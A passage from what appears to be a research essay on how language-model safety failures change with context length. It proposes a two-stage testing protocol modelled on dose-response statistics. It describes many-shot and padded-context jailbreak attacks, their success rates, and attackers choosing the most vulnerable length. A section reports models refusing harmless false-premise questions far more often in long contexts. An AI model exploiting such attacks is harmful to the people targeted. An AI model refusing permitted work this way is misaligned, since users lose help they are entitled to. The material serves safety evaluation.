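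If a model gives fewer harmful responses at longer lengths because it is losing ability, its scores on equally difficult harmless tasks should fall over the same range of lengths. A model that does harmless tasks as well at 128k as at 8k, but gives fewer harmful responses, would refute this explanation. DeepSeek-V3.1 came close to this pattern in the agent tests by Hadeliya and colleagues. Near the end of its context window, its score on harmful tasks fell back as refusals rose sharply, while its score on harmless tasks dropped little. If that small reversal was real, refusals probably explain more of it than lost ability does.

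### Gaps in safety training

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in attack success after 64 shots in Llama 3.1 8B. Small models may retain less of a long context than large ones. Alternatively, the model's safety training may have included many-shot attacks of a particular length. For example, training on attacks of about 128 shots might protect a model at that length and leave it more vulnerable at 64.

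Their results for another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, suggest that size alone doesn't explain the change in direction. Qwen has the same 128k window, but the strengthened attack kept becoming more successful against it up to 128 shots.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on examples of safe behavior after unsafe demonstrations in the context. Meta reported that this effectively neutralized even 256-shot attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the 42% success rate that Ma and colleagues measured for the plain attack at 128 shots. The training may have worked only on attacks that resembled Meta's own examples.

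Another result is weak evidence for this. On a set of 50 requests, the strengthened attack's success rate fell from 74% at 64 shots to 62% at 128. When Ma and colleagues added a defense that splits the text into different tokens, the rate rose from 74% to 78% over the same range. The model could therefore still give harmful responses at 128 shots, and perhaps its training had taught it to recognize long attacks only in their usual form. But the difference between 62% and 78% at 128 shots is only eight requests, which could be chance (*z* = 1.7).

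The length of safety training data seems to matter. *LongSafety: Enhance Safety for Long-Context LLMs* (2024), which is separate from the benchmark of the same name, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on safety data with long inputs. This improved safety more than training on a short-input version of the data.

A developer could test whether gaps in training cause the change by training two copies of one model on the same safety examples, with attacks of 16 shots for one copy and 128 for the other. If both copies had the same turning point, gaps in training would be an unlikely cause. This explanation also fits poorly with the clearest turning points so far, which came from contexts filled with ordinary essays, because training on harmful demonstrations would have to affect a very different kind of input.

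### Diminishing effects and dilution

Each additional harmful example may have less effect than the one before, while other text in the context dilutes the effect of all the examples. Diminishing effects alone would make a curve level off. It would turn down only if the dilution outweighed the effect of adding new examples.

Ma and colleagues measured how much attention each example in a 32-shot context gave to earlier examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, this share rose and then leveled off at around the 24th example. They suggest this may explain why further shots helped the attack so little. But the share would level off even if a model spread its attention evenly over everything it had read. With examples of equal length, the share would be about 69% for the second example, 95% for the tenth and 98% for the 24th. The plain attack's success rate also kept rising long after 24 shots.

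The many-shot study by Chen and colleagues contains a theoretical argument that the safety curve should level off. They treat reading harmful examples as a temporary form of fine-tuning, in which each example pushes the model's internal state toward compliance. Their formula averages these pushes. If the examples are similar, the average stays about the same however many there are, so the formula predicts an early plateau. But the internal states they recorded kept shifting through 16 examples, the most they tested, so the formula seems to leave out whatever makes the effect accumulate.

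To check for dilution, a tester could start with contexts that contain the same harmful examples, then add more examples to half of them and neutral text to the other half. Dilution predicts a fall only in the contexts with neutral text. Dilution cannot explain the drop that Ma and colleagues found after 64 shots, because they lengthened the context by adding more examples.

### Changes in how models use position

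How a model uses each part of its context may also change as the window fills. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight models on texts that filled 6% to 100% of each model's window, with a relevant passage at the start, middle or end. When the text filled up to about half the window, the models did worst with the passage in the middle. In longer texts, they no longer did better with the passage at the start than in the middle, and sometimes did worse. They still did better with the passage at the end.

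If safety instructions at the start of the context lose influence as the window fills, while the user's request at the end keeps its influence, the failure rate could rise again after an earlier decline. This would fit the late rebound that Kim and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B. An instruction at the start that loosens a model's limits would also lose influence, making failures rarer. That could help explain the fall in the essay experiment, which opened with such an instruction, but the fall came too early. Jailbreak success against Llama 3.1 70B had already dropped by almost half at 32k tokens, when the window was only a quarter full.

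Comparing models with different context windows could test whether the safety curve changes direction at a particular share of the window. Llama 3 70B has an 8k-token window and Llama 3.1 70B has a 128k-token window. If the share matters, a change at 6k tokens in the older model should correspond to one at about 96k in the newer model. A change at the same number of tokens in both would count against this explanation. Since the two models also differ in their training, a cleaner test would use one model and move the safety instructions from the start of the context to just before the request. If the curve still changed direction at the same point, the position of the instructions would probably not be the cause.

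### When a refusal is not caution

So far, a refusal has meant that a model recognized a harmful request and declined it. Models also refuse harmless requests, and in some cases they do so much more often as the context grows. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested this with an invented encyclopedia about solar systems, guilds and creatures. One type of question contained a false premise. For example, it might give a star's width as 500,000 kilometers and ask whether that was right, when the text said 412,000. The models rarely agreed with the false statement, but in long contexts they often declined to answer:

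| Refusal rate | 2k | 16k | 64k | 128k | 256k | 512k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 36.2% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 15.4% | – | – |

Sonnet 5's refusal rate changes direction three times, but these changes are weak evidence because Eliav used a different set of 20 questions at each length. A fixed set of 20 questions, repeated at every length, confirmed the overall rise.

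Some of these refusals probably occurred because the model couldn't do the task. At 128k, Haiku correctly answered between 38% and 87% of direct questions about the text, depending on how Eliav formatted it. A model can't reliably check a statement about a fact it can't find.

At 64k, Haiku declined 70% of the questions with a false premise, but inability doesn't explain these refusals, because every model still answered at least 98% of the direct questions correctly. Eliav suggests that developers may have trained models to avoid confident mistakes, which would make them more likely to decline when unsure. Eliav proposes testing this by comparing a model before and after such training. If both versions refused more often in long contexts, the model's architecture would be the more likely cause.

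These results may partly explain why Haiku 4.5's safe rate on implied harmful requests barely fell with length in the experiment by Fu, Shahgir and colleagues. Haiku may have been reluctant to answer questions in that setting even when they were harmless. The two experiments used different tasks, so this is only a possibility.

A refusal's wording does not reliably show its cause. When Chroma asked GPT-4.1 to copy lists of repeated words, the model refused 2.55% of the time, typically with lists of about 2,500 words or more. It used the same kind of apology that models give for harmful requests. Claude Opus 4 sometimes cited the risk of reproducing copyrighted text. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 said a chat history did not contain the dates it needed, although the dates were there.

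A test made up only of harmful requests can't separate these causes, because declining is always the right response. Eliav's experiment had a similar problem with questions about facts missing from the text. The models invented no answers in 5,760 responses, but a model that declined every question would have had the same result.

Testers can address this by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of similar difficulty. Let *q* be the refusal rate on the harmless requests and *r* the share of harmful requests that the model would decline out of caution alone. If harmful requests also trigger the other kinds of refusal at rate *q*, independently of caution, the total refusal rate on them is

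*T* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*

and therefore *r* = (*T* − *q*)/(1 − *q*).

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests at both 1k and 128k tokens. It refuses no harmless requests at 1k but 80% of them at 128k. After correcting for these unnecessary refusals, the refusal rate for harmful requests is still 90% at 1k but only (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 50% at 128k. If the developer fixed the unnecessary refusals without changing anything else, the model would respond to half of the harmful requests at 128k.

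The harmless requests have to appear at every length tested, because *q* can change with length. Haiku declined none of the false-premise questions at 2k, so a tester who measured *q* only there would mistake every refusal at 128k for caution. The requests should also be clearly harmless, or *q* will include some misplaced caution and the formula will understate *r*.

With open-weight models, testers could also look for the cause inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) identified separate internal directions for refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals due to safety. Adding either direction made models more likely to give the corresponding reason for a refusal. The strength of this effect varied between model families, so testers would have to check that it works in the model they are testing. Measuring both directions at each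 context length could then show which kind of refusal was becoming more common.

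## How to choose the lengths at which to test a model

Nobody can yet predict from a model's design the lengths at which its failure rate will start to rise or fall, so an evaluator has to look for failure bands by testing. Testing every length would cost too much. The evaluator has to choose which lengths to test and how many requests to send at each, and both choices depend on the purpose of the test. The calculations below combine ordinary sampling arithmetic with ideas from dose-response experiments. Applying those ideas to context length is an analogy, and no published safety evaluation appears to have followed the whole procedure.

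### The average rate and the highest rate

A developer who wants to know how many harmful responses a product will give needs the average failure rate over the lengths its users reach. If *w*(*L*) is the share of requests that arrive at context length *L*, and *f*(*L*) is the failure rate there, the average is

Σ *w*(*L*) · *f*(*L*)

Someone concerned about deliberate misuse needs to know the highest *f*(*L*) across all lengths the model accepts, because an attacker can choose the length. The table below uses the earlier invented curve, which peaks at 16k, and adds the share of use at each length, with most use at shorter lengths.

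| Context length (tokens) | 1k | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1% | 2% | 4% | 11% | 18% | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| Share of use | 40% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 7% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

The average failure rate is 4.4%, so an evaluator who accepts an average of 5% would pass this model. But an attacker who always used 16k tokens would succeed 18% of the time, and a company whose ordinary documents are that long would see the same failure rate without any attacker.

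Jones and colleagues draw a similar distinction between requests. Their "worst-query risk" is the highest probability of a bad response to any one request, and their "aggregate risk" is the probability that at least one of many requests produces a bad response. The same formula works for lengths. If an attacker tries a request once at each length and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is

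1 − (1 − *f*(1k)) · (1 − *f*(2k)) · … · (1 − *f*(128k))

For the invented model this is 43%, more than twice the rate at the worst single length.

To estimate the average, an evaluator should test mostly where people use the model. For a fixed number of tokens, the estimate is most precise when the number of requests at each length is proportional to

*w*(*L*) · √(*f*(*L*)(1 − *f*(*L*)) / *L*)

If 1k and 64k contexts were equally common and equally risky, the evaluator would send eight times as many requests at 1k but still use eight times as many tokens at 64k. To find the highest rate, the evaluator should ignore how often each length is used, because an attacker can still choose a length that almost nobody reaches by accident. The rest of the design is for finding the highest rate, which is the harder goal.

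### How far apart the lengths can be

Context windows cover such a wide range of lengths that it makes sense to measure the distance between two lengths in doublings. A failure band from *a* to *b* tokens is log₂(*b*/*a*) doublings wide, so bands from 10k to 20k and from 100k to 200k are each one doubling wide.

Suppose the tested lengths are *s* doublings apart and the band is *w* doublings wide. If *w* is at least *s*, the band is too wide to fit between two tested lengths, so it must contain at least one. If *w* is smaller than *s*, the band contains a tested length only when it starts no more than *w* doublings below that length. If the band is equally likely to start anywhere in the gap between two tested lengths, the chance that it contains one is *w*/*s*.

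| Width of the band | Tests 2 doublings apart | Tests 1 doubling apart | Tests half a doubling apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 doublings (such as 16k to 64k) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 doubling (16k to 32k) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Half a doubling (16k to 23k) | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| A quarter of a doubling (16k to 19k) | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |

Tests at 16k and 64k are two doublings apart, and a grid with that spacing has an even chance of hitting a band one doubling wide. These two tests miss one that runs from 24k to 48k. Adding a test at 32k would catch that band and any other between 16k and 64k that is at least one doubling wide.

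Spacing the test lengths evenly in tokens would be a poor choice. Eleven evenly spaced lengths between 1k and a million tokens would be about 105k apart, with none between 1k and 106k. The clearest published turning points come from the essay experiment by Kim, Lee and colleagues, and both of its peaks were at 8k, inside that gap.

Testing at successive doublings leaves a wide gap at the top of the range, between 512k and a million tokens. Failures confined to lengths from 700k to 900k, a band only 0.36 doublings wide, would fall inside that gap and be missed. If failures depend on how full the context window is, as the late rebound in Llama 3.1 70B might, an extra test at about three-quarters of the window is worth running.

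The width of a band also depends on the failure rate the evaluator will accept. In the essay experiment, Llama 3.1 8B exceeded a 5% failure rate at every tested length from 2k to 64k, a band at least five doublings wide. It exceeded 40% only at 8k and was below 40% at 4k and 16k, so that band was less than two doublings wide. Widely spaced test lengths can therefore be enough to detect a problem but not to measure how bad it gets.

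### How many requests to send at each length

A tested length inside a failure band reveals nothing if every request sent there happens to be refused. With *n* requests and a failure rate of *p*, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 5%, *n* is 58.4, so the evaluator needs 59 requests. A rate of 1% requires 299 requests, and a rate of 0.1% requires 2,995. *n* is about 3/*p*.

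These have to be different requests. Suppose that one request in 20 always gets a harmful response and the others never do. The overall rate is 5%, but an evaluator who sends six requests ten times each has only a 26% chance of including a bad one. Repeating a request does help measure how likely it is to get a harmful response. Jones and colleagues used such probabilities for 900 requests to forecast the worst-query risk for 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. By contrast, if one request in 10,000 gets a harmful response, a direct test with 59 requests has only a 0.6% chance of including one.

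If the model responds safely to all 59 requests at a length, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate there is below 5%. Declaring the model safe at all 11 lengths tested doesn't require a stricter standard. If the true failure rate at any one length were 5% or more, the model would pass at that length at most 5% of the time, so the chance of passing at all 11 could not be higher. A correction for multiple tests matters when the evaluator picks out one length as unsafe, because testing more lengths makes it more likely that one will look unsafe by chance.

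However, demanding a perfect score would fail almost every model. With a true failure rate of 1% at every length, the chance of 59 safe responses is 55% at one length and about 0.1% at all 11, if the outcomes are independent. A larger sample leaves room for a few failures. With 300 requests, an evaluator can use these rules for a 5% limit:

- With 8 failures or fewer, the rate is below 5%. A model with a true rate of 5% would do this well only 3.4% of the time.
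- With 22 failures or more, the rate is above 5%. A model with a true rate of 5% would do this badly 4.9% of the time.
- With 9 to 21 failures, the test is inconclusive and needs more requests.

A model with a true rate of 1% would pass more than 99% of the time.

### What the tokens cost

Sending one request at every doubling from 1,024 to 1,048,576 tokens takes

1,024 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 1,024 × 2,047 = 2,096,128 tokens

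The longest context uses half of the 2.1 million tokens, because each length is 1,024 tokens more than the sum of all the shorter ones. Adding an intermediate length between each pair of neighboring lengths, √2 times the lower one, takes another 1.48 million tokens, or about 70% more. The costs below use Anthropic's listed price for Claude Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens, and exclude the model's replies and the judge.

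| Length grid | Tokens for one request | Cost of 59 requests | Cost of 299 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling, 1k to 512k | 1.05 million | $494 | $2,506 |
| Every doubling, 1k to 1M | 2.10 million | $989 | $5,014 |
| Every doubling and midpoint, 1k to 1M | 3.58 million | $1,689 | $8,558 |

These sums are small for a leading developer but not for everyone. Hadeliya and colleagues say they tested only a few models because of their budget. They also stopped testing GPT-5 on harmless tasks at 10,000 tokens of padding, partly because of the expense, so they didn't measure its ability at the lengths where they tested its refusals.

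When money is limited, testing more lengths with fewer requests at each is often better. For the price of 59 requests at every doubling of length, an evaluator could send 34 at every doubling and every midpoint between doublings. Suppose the failure rate is 5% within some band of lengths and zero outside it. If the band is half a doubling wide, the first plan has a 50% chance of testing inside it and then a 95% chance of seeing a failure, or 48% overall. The second plan is certain to test inside the band and has an 83% chance of seeing a failure. If the band is a full doubling wide, the second plan sends 68 requests across at least two lengths inside it and has a 97% chance of seeing a failure, compared with 95% for the first plan.

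But each rate becomes less precise. With 34 requests, a measured rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The smaller test is suited to finding bands, and a later test can measure their rates more precisely.

Some hosts charge less for text they have already processed, so an evaluator can save money by placing the same padding before many requests. But then any peculiarity of that padding affects all the results at that length. A reasonable compromise is to use ten different padding texts and reuse each one across many requests.

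### What toxicologists know about placing doses

Toxicologists often make each dose a constant multiple of the last. *Guidance for statistical design and analysis of toxicological dose–response experiments* (Kappenberg, Duda and colleagues, 2023) warns that doses spaced this way, or by equal amounts, can miss the part of the curve that matters. If the experimenter knows the curve's general form, a few well-chosen doses do better. For the S-shaped curve most common in toxicology, the best design for estimating the whole curve uses only four doses, including zero.

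Schürmeyer, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Design of optimal concentrations for in vitro cytotoxicity experiments*, measured how much the choice of concentrations matters. They exposed human liver cells to valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, at 50 concentrations in each of six experiments, and treated the resulting curve as the truth. They then compared how precisely designs with only seven concentrations estimated the concentration that halves the cells' vitality. To reach the same precision, a design based mainly on a constant dilution factor needed 123 observations, the laboratory's usual concentrations needed 63, and a design calculated from nine plausible S-shaped curves, derived from earlier experiments on the drug, needed 25.

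The researchers also tried splitting the work into a preliminary experiment and a main one. This improved the constant-factor design and the laboratory's own design, but not the calculated one, which already used what was known about the curve. Evaluators of a new language model usually don't know the shape of its length-response curve, so a preliminary experiment should help them.

Curves from earlier models could roughly guide the choice of lengths. Schürmeyer and colleagues similarly planned a valproic acid experiment using curves for 76 other substances. At the median, their design located the half-vitality concentration better than the constant-factor design did, but it fit the whole curve less well. A developer could add tests near the lengths where its previous models did worst. It would still need the full grid, because the new model's failure band might be at other lengths.

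### Designs for finding a reversal

Hormesis is a pattern in which low doses have the opposite effect to high ones. Dette, Pepelyshev and Wong (2011), in *Optimal Experimental Design Strategies for Detecting Hormesis*, calculated the best doses to test for detecting it, given several possible dose-response curves. According to the 2010 version of their paper, these designs outperformed the one used in a study of birth defects "by a very wide margin" in many situations.

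*A web-based tool for designing experimental studies to detect hormesis* (Casero-Alonso, Pepelyshev and Wong, 2018) extended this work to a U.S. wastewater test. The test measures how many young a small water flea produces at concentrations of 0, 1.56, 3.12, 6.25 and 12.5, with a fifth of the observations at each. Apart from the zero, this is a doubling grid, much like the one above. The design was only 37% to 61% efficient at detecting hormesis, depending on the assumed curve, so it needed 1.6 to 2.7 times as many observations as the best design. The best designs put roughly 80% of observations at zero and the next-lowest dose, because they test whether the response at first moves in the unexpected direction.

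This efficiency depends on knowing the type of curve. When Casero-Alonso and colleagues planned for one type and the true curve was another, efficiency fell as low as 10%, even though both types have a single hump and look much alike on a chart. *Logistic Regression Models with Unspecified Low Dose–Response Relationships* (Kim, Wand and colleagues, 2021) describes the same trade-off, in which a model with a fixed form makes a small experiment more efficient but requires a strong assumption.

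The question for a language model is also different, because a dangerous band could begin far from the shortest length. Putting 80% of requests at 1k and 2k would take little compute but would reveal little about 32k. The maximin design, which Dette and colleagues also calculated, is more useful. It gives the best result in the least favorable of several plausible cases. For a single band that could be anywhere, the maximin grid is evenly spaced on the doubling scale, since moving any length closer to one neighbor widens the gap on its other side.

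A request with no added text is roughly equivalent to a zero dose, and results at every other length need to be compared with it. Kappenberg and colleagues recommend making the control group larger than the other groups, for example by a factor equal to the square root of the number of doses. Only 66 of the analyses they examined had a larger control group. With ten longer lengths and 100 requests at each, this rule would give about 316 requests with no added text. These would cost almost nothing to run because they are the shortest.

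### Comparing several possible shapes

An evaluator who tests each length separately makes poor use of the data, because results at one length also give information about neighboring lengths in the same band. Drug researchers use such information across doses with a method called MCP-Mod (multiple comparison procedure and modeling), which Janssen and Novartis asked the FDA to endorse for choosing doses in clinical trials. Before the trial, the researchers write down several shapes the dose-response curve might have. After it, they test whether the data show any of these shapes, then fit the best one or a combination to estimate the dose they want.

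The European Medicines Agency endorsed the method in its *Qualification Opinion of MCP-Mod as an efficient statistical methodology* (2014). The method's developers recommend testing four to seven doses besides the placebo, over more than a tenfold range, with three to seven candidate curve shapes. With too few shapes, none may resemble the true curve, while too many make the test less sensitive.

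To test for a shape, the researcher gives each dose a weight *c*ᵢ that is high where the shape is high and low where it is low, with the weights adding up to zero. If *y*ᵢ is the measured rate at each dose and SE is the standard error of one rate, the score is

*z* = Σ *c*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / (SE · √Σ *c*ᵢ²)

Suppose an evaluator sends 100 requests at each length to the invented model above and measures exactly the rates in the table. For a steady rise, the weights are −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7. For a hump around 16k, they are 1.5 at 16k, 0.5 at 8k and 32k, and −0.5 at the other five lengths. The average measured rate is 6.6%, so SE is about 2.5 points. The score is 1.3 for the steady rise, which is not significant, and 6.5 for the hump, which is highly significant, so an evaluator who checked only for a steady rise would have missed the problem.

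The highest score then has to pass a threshold that accounts for the number of shapes tried. The evaluator should choose humps at several positions, such as 4k, 16k and 64k, before looking at the results. This method may still miss a band much narrower than any of the humps, so the evaluator should also check each length separately.

EMA also warns about choosing a dose because its result looks particularly impressive. The highest of several measured rates is likely to be too high, because chance helps determine which rate comes out highest. Suppose the true failure rate is 7% at each of four lengths, and the evaluator sends 200 separate requests at each. The highest measured rate will on average be nearly 9%. The worst length in a scan therefore needs a second test with fresh requests.

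### Where language models differ from laboratory animals

A model starts afresh with each request, so an evaluator can send the same request at every context length. This removes most of the noise from some requests being riskier than others. Suppose 60 of 200 requests fail at 1k tokens and 80 of 200 fail at 16k. If the two lengths used separate sets of requests, the difference would have *z* = 2.1. If they used the same requests, and 30 changed from success to failure while 10 changed from failure to success, the paired test would give *z* = 20/√40 = 3.2.

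Data are also far cheaper than in dose-response studies. The most common sample size in the analyses that Kappenberg and colleagues examined was three replicates per dose, and an evaluator can easily afford hundreds of runs at each length. But longer contexts cost more to run, whereas a high dose of a chemical usually costs little more to give than a low one.

EMA notes that the developers of MCP-Mod do not recommend extrapolating beyond the tested doses. A language model's context window has a fixed limit, so evaluators can test the model at that limit and do not need to extrapolate.

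The most important difference is that attackers choose the context length. A developer could respond by blocking or monitoring inputs of the lengths at which its model fails. But if those lengths are in the middle of the context window, this would also affect ordinary users with documents of that length.

### A protocol in two stages

The protocol below is for a model with a 128k-token context window and an evaluator who accepts a failure rate of up to 5% at any length. The first stage searches for the length with the highest failure rate, and the second measures the failure rate at that length.

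1. Before testing, write down the length grid, the type of padding, the judge and the rules for what happens next.
2. Collect 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones of similar difficulty. Set aside another 300 of each for the second stage, and do not look at the model's responses to them.
3. Give each request its own padding text, placed before it. Cut the text to the required length so that each longer context contains the shorter ones.
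4. Send all 400 requests at each doubling from 1k to 128k, in random order, through the same provider. Hadeliya and colleagues point out that providers may add safety filters of their own, which the results can't separate from the model's behavior.
5. Have the judge read only the request and the response, without the padding, so that long contexts do not affect its verdict. For harmless requests, it records refusals separately from failed attempts.
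6. Clear every length with four or fewer harmful responses out of 200. A model with a true rate of 5% would do this well 2.6% of the time.
7. Around each length that isn't cleared, test the midpoints on both sides with the same requests.
8. Send the reserved requests at the length with the most failures and at 1k.

The results of the first stage might look like this, with the midpoints in the rows for 5.8k, 11.6k, 23k and 46k.

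| Context length (tokens) | Harmful responses (of 200) | Harmless tasks completed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1k | 2 | 98% | Cleared |
| 2k | 2 | 98% | Cleared |
| 4k | 3 | 98% | Cleared |
| 5.8k | 4 | 98% | Cleared |
| 8k | 6 | 97% | Not cleared |
| 11.6k | 9 | 97% | Not cleared |
| 16k | 15 | 97% | Not cleared |
| 23k | 21 | 96% | Not cleared, worst length |
| 32k | 13 | 93% | Not cleared |
| 46k | 5 | 88% | Not cleared |
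| 64k | 3 | 75% | Cleared |
| 128k | 3 | 25% | Cleared, with a reservation |

The first scan failed to clear 8k, 16k and 32k, so the evaluator tested the four midpoints, one of which was the worst length. Failure to clear a length isn't proof of a problem, because even a model with a true rate of 1% at every length has up to about a one-in-three chance of missing the standard at one or more of the eight lengths. Such a miss only leads to a few extra tests.

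In the second stage, suppose the model fails on 27 of the 300 fresh harmful requests at 23k and on 3 at 1k. A model with a true failure rate of 5% would fail on 27 or more only 0.3% of the time, so the evaluator can conclude this one exceeds the limit. The best estimate of its failure rate at 23k is now 9%, with a margin of error from about 6% to 13%. The 10.5% from the first stage was probably a little too high because it was the largest of twelve results.

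Pairing the results by request shows that the longer context raised the failure rate. If 25 requests failed only at 23k and one failed only at 1k, then *z* = 24/√26 = 4.7. The evaluator could repeat the test at 23k with a different kind of padding to find out whether the length or the particular text was responsible. The failure rate may also peak between the tested lengths, so 9% is an estimated lower bound on the highest rate.

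The low rate of harmful responses at 128k may partly reflect lost ability. The model gave harmful responses to three of 200 harmful requests, or 1.5%, but completed only a quarter of the harmless tasks. If it was equally likely to fail at the harmful tasks it attempted, it was willing to help with about 1.5% / 0.25 = 6% of the harmful requests. The current model passes at this length, but it might not after an update that improved its long-context ability. At 23k the model completed 96% of the harmless tasks, so lost ability has almost no effect on the harmful-response rate there.

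The first scan takes 104 million input tokens, the midpoints 35 million and the second stage 15 million. At $8 per million tokens, the whole protocol costs about $1,230. If the developer then trains the model to refuse more reliably at 23k, the evaluator should repeat the full scan with new requests, because the training could move the failure band to other lengths as well as shrink it.

If all eight lengths had passed the first scan, the evaluator could have been 95% confident that the failure rate was below 5% at each of them. Any band of lengths spanning at least one doubling would have contained one of the eight. The scan could still have missed a narrower band, or failures that depend on a type of padding the evaluator did not try.

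### Whether the longest context is enough

Testing a model with a full context window would be enough if failure rates only rose with length, because a model that was safe at that length would also be safe with less text. The published results for Claude 2.0 under many-shot jailbreaking and for GPT-oss-120b on implied requests fit that pattern.

Some models are least safe at a length shorter than the longest tested. Fu and colleagues' experiment with implied requests used contexts of up to 64k. When the results for the three ways of implying a request are pooled, 6 of the 15 models were least safe at 64k, 6 at 16k, and 2 with no added text. For the remaining model, 16k and 64k tied as the least safe lengths. Several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but not all of them.

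| Share of safe responses, implied requests | No added text | 16k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 19% | 22% |

Qwen3-Next was unsafe 56% of the time with no added text and 40% of the time at 64k (*z* = 3.9). Gemini 2.5 Flash was also less safe in the short context (*z* = 4.8). It may have become safer at 64k partly because it had more trouble piecing the request together, but an evaluator who tested only at 64k would still have underestimated the danger in short contexts. GPT-5.1 may also have become safer again after 16k, though the evidence is weaker. The most extreme case is Llama 3.1 8B in the essay experiment, which failed most often at 8k and never at 128k.

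If each test length is double the one before, the longest costs about as much to test as all the shorter ones combined, so adding ten shorter lengths to a test at a million tokens only roughly doubles the bill. An evaluator who can't afford that could send half as many requests at each length and cover the whole range for about the original price of testing the longest alone.
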